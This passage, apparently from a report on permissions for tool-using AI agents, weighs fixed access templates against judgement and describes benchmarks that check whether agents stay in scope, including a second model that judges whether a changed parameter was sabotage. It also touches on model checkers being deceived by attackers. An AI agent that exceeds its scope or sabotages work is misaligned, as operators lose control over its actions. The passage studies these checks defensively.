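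- **Proof that the task is possible.** A strict policy can forbid something the task requires. *Permission Denied* (2026) therefore runs a known solution under its strictest policy before it judges any agent.
- **Some reading of logs.** In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within an agreed scope, a mechanical check can't settle every case, so a second model reads the full sequence of actions. Code can easily detect that an agent opened project B. It is much harder for code to decide whether a changed parameter was a correction or sabotage.

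### Evidence that would favour rules or judgement

The strongest evidence for fixed rules would come from a test in which cluster staff wrote templates for common jobs before seeing the tasks. If agents using those templates finished nearly as much work as agents with full access, and almost never reached another project, there would be little reason to rely on anyone's judgement for those jobs. That result seems likely for debugging, where the limit can match the project's boundary. The test would have to measure wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends.

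The case for relying on judgement would be stronger if many refused requests turned out to be legitimate needs that the template writers hadn't foreseen. Operators would then have to decide whether a model or a person should handle the exceptions. Before using a model in that role, such as the separate checker that Kanchi tried, they would need evidence that it can withstand attackers who try to deceive it.

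The most useful experiment on people would repeat Yan's study with cluster administrators, using requests that name the tenants, the reason and the time limit. If administrators refused nearly every unnecessary request, temporary access with approval would be a good way to investigate a slow cluster. If they approved two thirds of those requests, the operator would do better to give the agent only the statistics and read the three logs personally.
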